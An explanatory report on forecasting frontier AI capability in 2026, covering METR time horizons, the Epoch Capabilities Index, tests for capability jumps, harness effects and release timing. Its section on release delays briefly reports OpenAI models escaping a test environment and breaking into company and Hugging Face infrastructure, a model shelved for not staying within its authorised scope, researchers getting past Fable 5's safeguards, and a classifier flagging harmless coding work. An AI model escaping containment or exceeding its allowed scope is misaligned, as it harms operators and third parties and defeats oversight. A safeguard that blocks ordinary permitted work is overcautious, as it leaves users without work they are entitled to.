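# Capability jumps in the frontier models of 2026 and the difficulty of forecasting what AI agents can do

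## Models, agents and the measures used to forecast them

A forecast of AI capability is an estimate of what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. Companies use these forecasts to decide which work to hand to AI and when, and governments use them to decide when to introduce rules. Many AI developers also want them because they have committed to matching their safeguards to measured capabilities. In 2026 the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, released stronger models every few weeks, and forecasts for the end of the year were often out of date within months. To make or check a forecast, one first has to know which systems it covers and what scale it uses to measure them.

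### Models, harnesses and agents

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in March 2023 but was far behind by 2025.

A language model on its own only turns input into output, so it cannot open a file or run a program. To do those things it needs a harness, also called a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and lets it run as an agent. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a terminal.

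*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic harness that works as a loop. The model writes one command, the harness executes it and returns the output, and the model writes the next, until it submits an answer or uses up its allowance. OpenAI's o1 seemed to struggle with tools, so the researchers, most of them at the non-profit testing organisation METR, gave it a more elaborate harness. In this harness, the model drafts a plan, proposes six commands (three that follow the plan and three that ignore it) and grades each one twice. The harness then runs the command with the highest average grade.

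The same model can therefore do better or worse depending on the software around it, though the size of the effect varies. When METR (2026) moved its tests from its own platform to the open-source platform Inspect, it ran five models on both. The length of task that OpenAI's o3 could complete half the time fell from 94 minutes to 78, while for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 it rose from 122 to 164. These numbers are noisy, but a task-by-task comparison showed a statistically significant loss for o3 and the older GPT-4o. On a larger set of tasks, with three models, the difference nearly vanished. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post otherwise critical of METR's tests, reports that METR also found no difference when it tried Claude Code and Codex, the coding harnesses of Anthropic and OpenAI.

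The choice among competent harnesses seems to matter little on METR's tasks, but a bad match between model and harness can matter more. Kwa and colleagues report that careful preparation can change a model's performance a great deal, and they spent two to three engineer-weeks on it for o1. Some gains in what agents can do will come from better harnesses, without a new model.

### Scores, work and effects

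A forecast of what agents can do may predict a benchmark score, success at real work, or an effect such as revenue. These three can change at very different rates.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score models. Benchmarks are useful for forecasting because people can agree afterwards on what happened, usually thanks to automated marking. Their weakness is saturation, which occurs when the best models score so high that the results no longer distinguish them. This can happen soon after a benchmark is enlarged. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) called its newly enlarged task suite nearly saturated.

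Success at real work means the share of tasks an agent finishes, counting only tasks that somebody needed done. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that agents completed 23% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46% in October. Success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

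The effects of agents also depend on prices, how much checking the output needs and whether people choose to use them. The same OpenAI report puts the median researcher's daily use of agents in October at $2,400 at list prices, up 62% in one month. By comparison, the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks took seven months to double.

A forecast can be right about benchmark scores and wrong about the work agents can do. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) noted that models with rapidly rising scores could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. The writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends badly overstate the length of the research tasks that agents complete inside OpenAI and Google. Forecasters therefore have to specify which quantity they are predicting before anyone can score the forecast.

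### The time horizon

The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa and colleagues introduced it as a practical measure in 2025 because scores on separate benchmarks do not share a unit, whereas human working time gives a common scale. A 2019 model scores zero on a hard benchmark and a 2025 model scores full marks on an easy one, so neither benchmark is useful for comparing the two.

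The first step is to time people on a set of tasks. The original suite had 170. Of these, 66 were tiny, taking between a second and half a minute, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 took between one minute and 30 hours and covered software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The other seven were research-engineering tasks of eight hours each. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average suited to quantities that vary by multiples. Leaving out failed attempts probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.

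Each agent then made about eight attempts at each task, using the same tools as the people had, and a program scored the results. For tasks scored on a scale, the researchers set a pass mark to represent human performance. On the eight-hour tasks, for example, an agent passed if it matched the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

The last step is to fit a curve. For each agent, the researchers looked for the logistic (S-shaped) curve that best matches its record of passes and failures:

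p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b (log h − log t)))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h and b are the two numbers to estimate. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope b determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Set p to 0.8. The exponential term must then equal 1/4, because 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 0.8, and taking natural logarithms gives b (log h − log t) = ln 4. The t that satisfies this is the 80% horizon:

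log h80 = log h − ln 4 / b

With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A flatter curve widens the gap, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is the standard example. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model's 50% horizon on METR's original suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, the highest METR had published, while its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. The two differ by a factor of nearly 11, compared with the factors of four to six that Kwa and colleagues had found in earlier models. Solving the equation for b gives a slope of about 0.58. On this curve, the model should succeed at 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks.

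The 50% horizon was a record, but the 80% horizon was roughly the same as that of older models. Part of this difference comes from the method, since the 80% figure is not an independent measurement. The fitted curve has only two parameters, so better results on long tasks can flatten it and lower the 80% horizon, as a METR researcher explains in a note on the measure's limits (METR, 2026).

### What the time horizon does not mean

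The hours in a time horizon describe the difficulty of the task, not how long an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

An agent with a two-hour time horizon cannot take over a quarter of an eight-hour workday. One reason is that the people METR timed came to each task cold, as a new hire or freelancer would. When Kwa and colleagues gave such contractors real issues from their own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. That ratio rests on a handful of issues, but if it held generally, a task of 4 hours 49 minutes would take someone already familiar with the work between 16 minutes and an hour.

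Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR's researcher estimates that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for vision-based computer use than for software. Even within the original suite, agents did worse on "messy" tasks. The researchers counted 16 features that make real work awkward, such as a scarce resource or a changing environment, and each extra feature was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower. Their average task had three of these features, while writing a good research paper would have between nine and fifteen.

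A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon does not mean an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knows which third a task belongs to can predict the result much better than from the horizon alone.

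Finally, a time horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it, so a forecast of "a 40-hour horizon" means little unless it names the suite. When METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the model was the same. A later METR post on its modelling assumptions (2026) reported a correction that cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. METR also came to regard any value above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new round of measurements. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and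 METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other common scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which has no human unit. Epoch AI, a research organisation, computes a single score for each model from 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. The method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), borrows from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different papers. Because many models have taken several of the same benchmarks, a statistical fit can estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together. The curve is again logistic, and a model should score 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Benchmarks also differ in slope. A model needs to gain about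 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a test built from abstract puzzles, and about 35 to do so on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark that is equally difficult but has a shallower curve. Steep benchmarks separate similar models well but saturate quickly. Combining many benchmarks lets the index continue after individual ones have saturated, but readers cannot tell from an ECI of 160 alone what a model can do.

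### Growth, intervals and calibration

To turn a measurement into a forecast, one needs a rate. The doubling time is the time in which a growing quantity, here usually the time horizon, doubles. If it stays constant, then

h(later) = h(now) × 2^(days elapsed / doubling time)

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the time horizon of models released from 2019 to early 2025 doubled every 207 days. At that rate, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes grows to about 16 hours in a year. At the 89-day doubling time that METR's January 2026 revision gave for models released since 2024, it grows to about 83 hours. Both calculations also treat every doubling as an equal step, although Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, find that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

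Because of such doubts, a useful forecast gives a range. Suppose a forecaster's median for the best 50% horizon a year from now is 16 hours, with an 80% interval from 8 to 40 hours. The forecaster thinks the horizon is equally likely to be above or below 16 hours, and has an 80% chance of being between 8 and 40 hours. The remaining 20% is normally split evenly between outcomes below and above the interval.

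If the answer turns out to be 30 hours, this one case can't show whether the forecaster was any good. Judging that takes a record of many forecasts, which can be checked for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the forecast events happen. Over 50 forecasts of this kind, about 40 of the intervals should contain the outcome, and about 25 outcomes should lie above the median. If only 25 intervals contain the outcome, and nearly all the other outcomes lie above their intervals, the forecaster's ranges were too narrow and too low. Even 50 forecasts may be weaker evidence than they seem, since one unexpectedly strong year for AI can make all of them too low.

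Published intervals do not all account for the same sources of uncertainty. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, reflects uncertainty about what the model could do when it was tested. Kwa and colleagues projected when agents would reach a horizon of one working month, with an 80% interval about two years wide. That interval left out possible changes in the trend and differences between the test tasks and real work, which they said make up most of the uncertainty.

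## How to tell a capability jump from ordinary progress

A capability jump is a gain from one release that is clearly larger than the earlier trend predicts for the time elapsed. Forecasters need to tell jumps from ordinary gains because forecasts already account for ordinary gains, but a jump is a reason to revise them. Developers set records so often in 2026 that a record by itself is no evidence of a jump.

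### Releases and changes of lead

The table lists the main frontier releases from November 2025 to November 2026. Most scores come from the data Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026. The last column gives the value of Epoch AI's trend line on each model's release date. The trend is a straight line fitted to the models that set a record on release, starting with OpenAI's first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) in September 2024. TecAdmin (2026) compiled the October and November dates from the developers' announcements.

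| Date | Model | Developer | ECI | Trend on that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.1 | 154.1 |
| 24 Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 150.0 | 154.3 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 155.0 | 157.1 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.2 | 157.1 |
| 19 Feb 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 154.6 | 157.7 |
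| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.6 | 158.2 |
| 7 Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (announced, not generally released) | Anthropic | – | 159.5 |
| 16 Apr 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 155.9 | 159.9 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| 28 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 157.7 | 161.5 |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| 9 Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 161.1 | 163.1 |
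| 24 Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 161.6 | 163.7 |
| 3 Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 167 | 165.3 |
| 22 Sep 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | – | 166.0 |
| 13 Oct 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | – | 166.8 |
| 9 Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | – | 167.9 |
| 10 Nov 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | – | 167.9 |
| 17 Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | – | 168.2 |
| 18 Nov 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | – | 168.2 |

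GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and by June 2026 the lead had changed 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead after GPT-4's, at a little over three months.

The lead passes between models, which need not come from rival companies. Between February and April 2026, OpenAI overtook its own previous leader three times in a row. The steps are also small. At 14 points a year, the trend rises by 1.9 points in seven weeks, and the record-setting models from o1 to Claude Fable 5 added an average of 2.2 points each. GPT-5 Pro took the lead from GPT-5 by 0.3 points. Steady progress is therefore enough to produce a new leader every seven weeks when developers release models often.

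### A test for a jump

To test for a jump, subtract the gain that the trend predicts from the gain that occurred:

excess = (new score − old score) − rate × days elapsed / 365

To count as a jump, a model's improvement must exceed the trend by much more than the usual scatter around it. The comparison must account for the number of days between releases, because a model that comes out after a long gap should beat its predecessor by more.

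MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* notes that GPT-6 Astra set a new ECI record. The score rose 4.5 points in 86 days, from 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI first estimated the trend since April 2024 at about 15 points a year, which predicts a gain of 3.5 points over that period, so the actual gain was 1.0 point above trend. Its later estimate of 14 points a year since September 2024 predicts 3.3 points, which puts the gain 1.2 points above trend.

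GPT-6 Astra's excess of 1.2 points is smaller than is typical for a record-setting model. The same subtraction for the twelve record-setters from o1 to Claude Fable 5 gives excesses from −2.1 to +2.3 points, with a typical size (the root mean square) of 1.5. If a jump means an excess of at least twice the typical size, or about 3 points, GPT-6 Astra would have needed a score of about 169. No record-setter since o1 has had an excess that large.

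Measuring a jump from the previous record carries any error in the old score into the result. GPT-5 Pro was 2.2 points below the trend line, so the next record-setter, Gemini 3 Pro, shows an excess of 1.1 points even though it was a point below the line. Comparing the new score with the line avoids this problem. Epoch AI publishes a 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model at each date. It calculates the interval by refitting the trend on 500 resampled versions of the scores and adding the scatter of models around each fitted line. For 3 September the interval runs from 162.0 to 170.8, and GPT-6 Astra is well inside it. A model released on 17 November would have to score above 174.3 to count as a jump.

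About one record-setting model in twenty should land above the interval by chance. At the recent rate of about seven records a year, that would mean a false alarm roughly every three years.

The test finds a jump in 2024. Until then, the best models had gained about six points a year. On that trend, a record-setting model in mid-December 2024 should have scored about 134, with an upper limit of 139. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7. The smaller o1-mini, released three months earlier, scored 136.6, which was well above the trend but below the upper limit for that date. The test would therefore have missed the jump when the first reasoning models came out and detected it at the second release. Even this slightly overstates the test's performance, because Epoch AI fitted the older trend with hindsight, using models released up to February 2025.

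Scores also have to come from the same edition of the index, because Epoch AI re-estimates every model when new results arrive and sometimes adds benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that seven newly tracked benchmarks would feed into the index. In an edition from early summer, Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3. By September the order had reversed, with Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7. Comparing GPT-6 Astra's 167 with Claude Fable 5's earlier score would give a gain of 6.0 points and an excess of 2.7, with more than half of that excess due to the change of edition.

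### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

A single benchmark can move much faster than the index. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether a model can work out how to act in unfamiliar interactive environments. The best model scored about 0.5% in March. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September. On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of the foundation called the model "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance".

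We cannot fully apply the jump test to these gains, because three readings with no earlier trend give no scatter to compare them with. We can still compare the two steps to see which was more surprising. They were about equally fast in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), the scale on which logistic curves like those behind the ECI are straight lines. The first step was 4.5 units in about four months and the second was 1.4 units in 41 days, or about one unit a month in both cases. The second looks far more abrupt in percentage points (33 points, after 30 in the first step), but percentages are misleading near 0 and 100.

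A further check is to compare the gains on ARC-AGI-3 with those expected from the models' ECI scores. If ARC-AGI-3 were as steep as the original ARC-AGI, where about 13 ECI points separate a score of 20% from one of 80%, the 5.4 points between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra would raise a score of 30% to about 58%, close to the 62.7% that GPT-6 Astra achieved. The 6.6 points between Claude Opus 4.6, the March leader, and Claude Opus 5 would have raised 0.5% only to 2%. This suggests that if either result was a jump, it was Claude Opus 5's in July, though the estimate is rough because the true slope of ARC-AGI-3 is unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol, released the same month with an ECI only half a point below that of Claude Opus 5, scored 7.8%, which is further evidence that the July result was specific to the model and the test.

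GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day, using different harnesses. The lower score comes from the foundation's standard harness, which treats all developers' models alike, and the higher one from an adapter that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that a score that changes this much with the adapter measures the whole system. Both results are genuine, and customers who run GPT-6 Astra with those features get the benefit of them.

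Comparing a new model in its best harness with an old model in the standard one can exaggerate a capability jump. A commenter objected to such a comparison in a forum thread that kibae opened under the title *GPT-6 Astra*. The published scorecard showed GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% but also gave an estimate of around 30% for the same model with the OpenAI harness. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7% in the standard harness, or from about 30% to 99.9% in the OpenAI harness. Comparing 7.8% with 99.9% mixes the two harnesses and credits the new model with gains that its predecessor could have shared. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had no published result at the time, as Willison (2026) noted in *GPT-6 Astra* on launch day.

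### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 and said it was too dangerous to release because it could find security flaws and exploit them. Many people saw this as a step change. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI progress, countered that the model was close to the ECI trend.

Epoch AI's September data contain no score for Claude Mythos Preview. The nearest substitute is Claude Fable 5, released in June. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, it uses the same base model as Claude Mythos 5, the preview's successor, with extra safeguards. Claude Fable 5 was half a point above the trend line on its release date, which supports Marcus. But the preview came two months earlier, in April. If it was already as capable as Claude Fable 5, it was three points above the line at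 that time, further than any record-setter since September 2024. That is still inside Epoch AI's interval, which then reached 164. Anthropic also probably improved the model between April and June, in which case the preview was less than three points above the line.

Other results for Claude Fable 5 can support either side. The model scored 64.9 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiled from ten evaluations. That was only 5.7% more than Claude Opus 4.8 had scored twelve days before, though it may slightly understate the base model's ability because the safeguards sent about 8% of the work to Claude Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that the model scored 88% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, against about 75% for GPT-5.5.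 Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on that tier.

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "capability" for different things. Anthropic's warning was about cybersecurity, while the ECI averages over dozens of benchmarks, which dilutes a large gain in one field. Claude Mythos Preview could have been both a jump in cybersecurity and ordinary progress overall. Someone forecasting attacks on software should look for jumps on cybersecurity tasks rather than in the ECI.

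### Jumps that users notice

People who use agents every day can also notice jumps through changes in what they can do with them. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes three such changes.

The first jump came in November 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5. One Claude Code user had previously needed to correct the agent so often that it did not clearly save him time. Opus 4.5 was the first model whose results he found generally right without correction. Claude Code was already nine months old, so he attributes the change to the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models had a similar effect on its Codex agent that month.

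The second came with Claude Fable 5 in June and July. Willison defines a "Fable class" model as one that can solve a problem by brute force if the user sets a goal and provides the tools. Claude Fable 5 built a screenshot tool and a local logging server when asked to help track down a display glitch in Safari. Willison later gave Claude Opus 5.5 and then Claude Fable 5.2 access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and they located a mysterious beep to within about 40 centimetres.

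The third, in September and October, was in 3D modelling and games. The games that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made for him in August were dull. When he told Claude Opus 5.5 to make a strategy game much more fun, it spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing it, and he found the result deeply entertaining.

The first of these changes barely shows on the ECI. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150.0, level with GPT-5 from three months earlier and more than four points below the trend for record-setting models. Claude Fable 5 was not a jump on the index either, as shown above.

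A steady rise in reliability can produce a sudden change in usefulness. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. Giving it to an agent takes 15 minutes of instructions and checking, and if the agent fails, the user spends another 30 minutes untangling the result and then an hour doing the task. The expected time is 15 + 90 × (1 − p) minutes, where p is the agent's chance of success. At a 45% success rate, using the agent takes 64.5 minutes on average, which is longer than doing the task by hand. At 55% it takes 55.5 minutes, so an improvement of ten percentage points has made the agent worth using.

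Willison is one programmer writing with hindsight, and he mentions that the December holidays gave many people time to try the new tools. His account is good evidence of when agents became useful for his kind of work. People doing other work would have reached that point at a different time, or not yet have reached it.

Users can also find it hard to recognise a jump while it is happening. Two weeks after the release of Claude Fable 5.2, Willison could not decide whether it was a fourth inflection point or an incremental improvement, though he was getting far more done. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi recommends the model for difficult, complex or long tasks but does not find it appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. Anthropic's own results are also uneven. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of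 IPO*, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Claude Fable 5.1. It scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a coding benchmark, up from 56.3%, but trailed Gemini 4 Carbon on a benchmark of business workflows.

The size of GPT-6.2 Astra's gain depends on whether one counts cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments, at less than a third of the cost. That would be a modest gain in score, but the fall in cost could matter more for forecasting how much work companies hand to agents.

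### Whether capability has units

The jump test assumes that an ECI point represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale, which may not be true. The spacing of the scores depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows a logistic curve of the same basic shape. Other curves could fit the data about as well and keep the models in nearly the same order, but place them closer together in some parts of the scale and further apart in others. The size of a jump may therefore depend partly on the choice of curve.

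Hours are the natural unit for time horizons, but they make it harder to tell a jump from ordinary progress. METR's 50% horizon was about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, ten weeks later. Measured in hours, that one upgrade was a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Claude Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes. The gain was about 1.3 doublings, which is fast but unremarkable given that the trend since 2024 predicted 0.8.

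The objection is right that there is no fact about whether GPT-6 Astra was "twice as big an advance" as Claude Fable 5. But it matters less for the jump test, which depends only on whether a result was surprising. If someone stretched the upper part of the ECI so that each point there counted double, the ends of the prediction interval would move along with GPT-6 Astra's score, and the score would still fall inside the interval. The forecaster does need a scale on which past progress was regular, chosen before the new result arrives. A straight line fitted to hours would make almost every new record look like a jump.

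A change in the mix of tests is a more serious threat, because it can alter the order of the models as well as the distances between them. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* describes how the scores of two unchanged models shifted in September, when Artificial Analysis published three versions of its index in about a week. In the first, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61. Four days later the company added new evaluations and dropped GPQA Diamond, a saturated science test, and the lead shrank to 57 to 55. Three days after that, it added two more tests, and the models tied at 53.

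The comparison between GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, also changed. In its first assessment, quoted by OODA Loop, Artificial Analysis found that the two models performed similarly on the index. On the third version of the index, GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

The one clear jump on the ECI, o1 in 2024, may be partly due to the same effect. Many of the benchmarks that appeared around then tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of the new reasoning models. Epoch AI checked the index against METR's time horizon and a separate index of mathematics tests. Growth in the time horizon also sped up in late 2024, which is evidence that the jump was not purely an artefact of the benchmarks. This evidence is weaker than it would be if the two measures were independent, because METR's suite also moves from very short tasks to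 longer chains of reasoning at about the level models had reached by then.

The safest way to compare an old model with a new one is to run both on the same version of the same tests, in the same harness. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, PYMNTS reported. Claude Fable 5 had scored 64.9 in June, but by September its score on the revised index was 50.

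## Why frequent releases make forecasts go out of date

A forecast can go out of date without any capability jump. Between 9 and 18 November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released four of the models in the table above, so an assessment of the best available agents finished on 8 November missed all four. Even steady progress is hard to track because forecasters can't observe it continuously. They see it only when a company releases a model and somebody tests it, and the results also depend on the software and computing power that users add.

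### Steady progress arrives in steps

Suppose that what developers can build improves smoothly, with the time horizon doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is a little slower than the 89 days METR estimated in January. Customers do not see this smooth curve. They see the best released model, whose horizon stays where it is until a better model comes out. On its release date the model is on the curve, and afterwards it falls behind:

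lag in doublings = days since release / doubling time

The lag is greatest just before the next release. With a gap of seven weeks, the median time a model has led the ECI, the lag reaches 0.45 doublings, which puts the curve at 1.4 times the horizon of the best released model. With a gap of four months, the lag reaches 1.1 doublings, which puts the curve at about 2.2 times that horizon.

One early or late release can therefore decide whether a year-end forecast is right. Suppose the curve passes 40 hours on 31 December, and the nearest releases are on 1 September and 5 January. The best model released by 31 December then has a horizon of about 19 hours. If the company brings the January release forward by two weeks, to 22 December, that rises to 38 hours. The change makes a forecast of 25 to 60 hours right instead of wrong, although the rate of progress is the same.

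A trend line fitted to models on their release dates overestimates what will be available on a fixed day, because the best released model on a random day is on average half a release gap old. The overestimate is about 17% when releases are seven weeks apart and 47% when they are four months apart. A forecast will be too low if it assumes that today's best model will still be the best when readers act on it. At the doubling time used in these estimates, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year.

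### Release dates are company decisions

Rivalry can bring a release forward. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 AI model with improved capabilities* describes a reported "code red" in early December 2025, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, paused side projects and moved staff to speed up work in response to Google's Gemini 3. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, about three weeks after Gemini 3 Pro, and its Pro version beat Google's model by two points on the ECI. If OpenAI had waited until January, the highest ECI score at the end of 2025 would have been lower by about seven weeks of progress.

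In 2026 most of the known changes were delays or restrictions. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but gave it only to selected partners, to help defend software. General customers had to wait until 9 June for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a few trusted partners received Mythos 5, the version of the model with fewer safeguards, on the same day.

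Three days later the US government placed export controls on both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them. It had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify flaws in software. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The company maintains that the Amazon researchers' work exposed no special ability, because every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but if the conclusion is right, no study of capability trends could have predicted the withdrawal.

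The controls lasted 18 days. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed their relaxation, and customers regained access on 1 July. Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it flagged more harmless coding and debugging work than before. Blocked requests went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 was less useful to some programmers in July than in June.

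OpenAI's delays followed an incident in July, when its models escaped a test environment and broke into parts of the company's own infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models intended for deployment. It released GPT-6 Astra in September after a delay to strengthen security. A two-week pause has little effect on a long trend, since at a doubling time of 3.6 months it lowers the horizon by about 9%, but it can push a release past the date on which a forecast resolves.

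The Associated Press reported another training pause in late September. Within days Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Because the obstacle was the model's behaviour, a forecaster who correctly predicted its abilities could still have been wrong about whether anyone could buy it.

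OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a gain of nine percentage points over GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work done through a command line, at less than a third of the cost. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra mattered a great deal to a forecast for 31 October but much less to one for 31 December, because a stronger successor was out by then.

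A release can also make a forecast out of date without setting a record. *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind Claude Fable 5.2. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, about the same as GPT-6 Astra, but cost $1.01 per task compared with GPT-6 Astra's $6.24. Anyone who had budgeted in September for work at GPT-6 Astra's level needed a new estimate by late November.

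### The strongest model in existence and the strongest on sale

Forecasters who ask about "the best model" may mean the best one that exists or the best one customers can use. In spring 2026 these were different models. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March, ten to fourteen weeks before Fable 5 went on general sale. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9 over a delay of that length. Anthropic had the model before METR did, so the full delay was longer.

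It is harder to say how far ahead Mythos Preview was. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon and estimates 87 hours for Mythos Preview. That increase is 2.9 doublings, which would take more than eight months at METR's rate of one doubling every 89 days, but the two models were announced only two months apart. The analysis also cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert over 40 hours, although three tasks is a very small sample.

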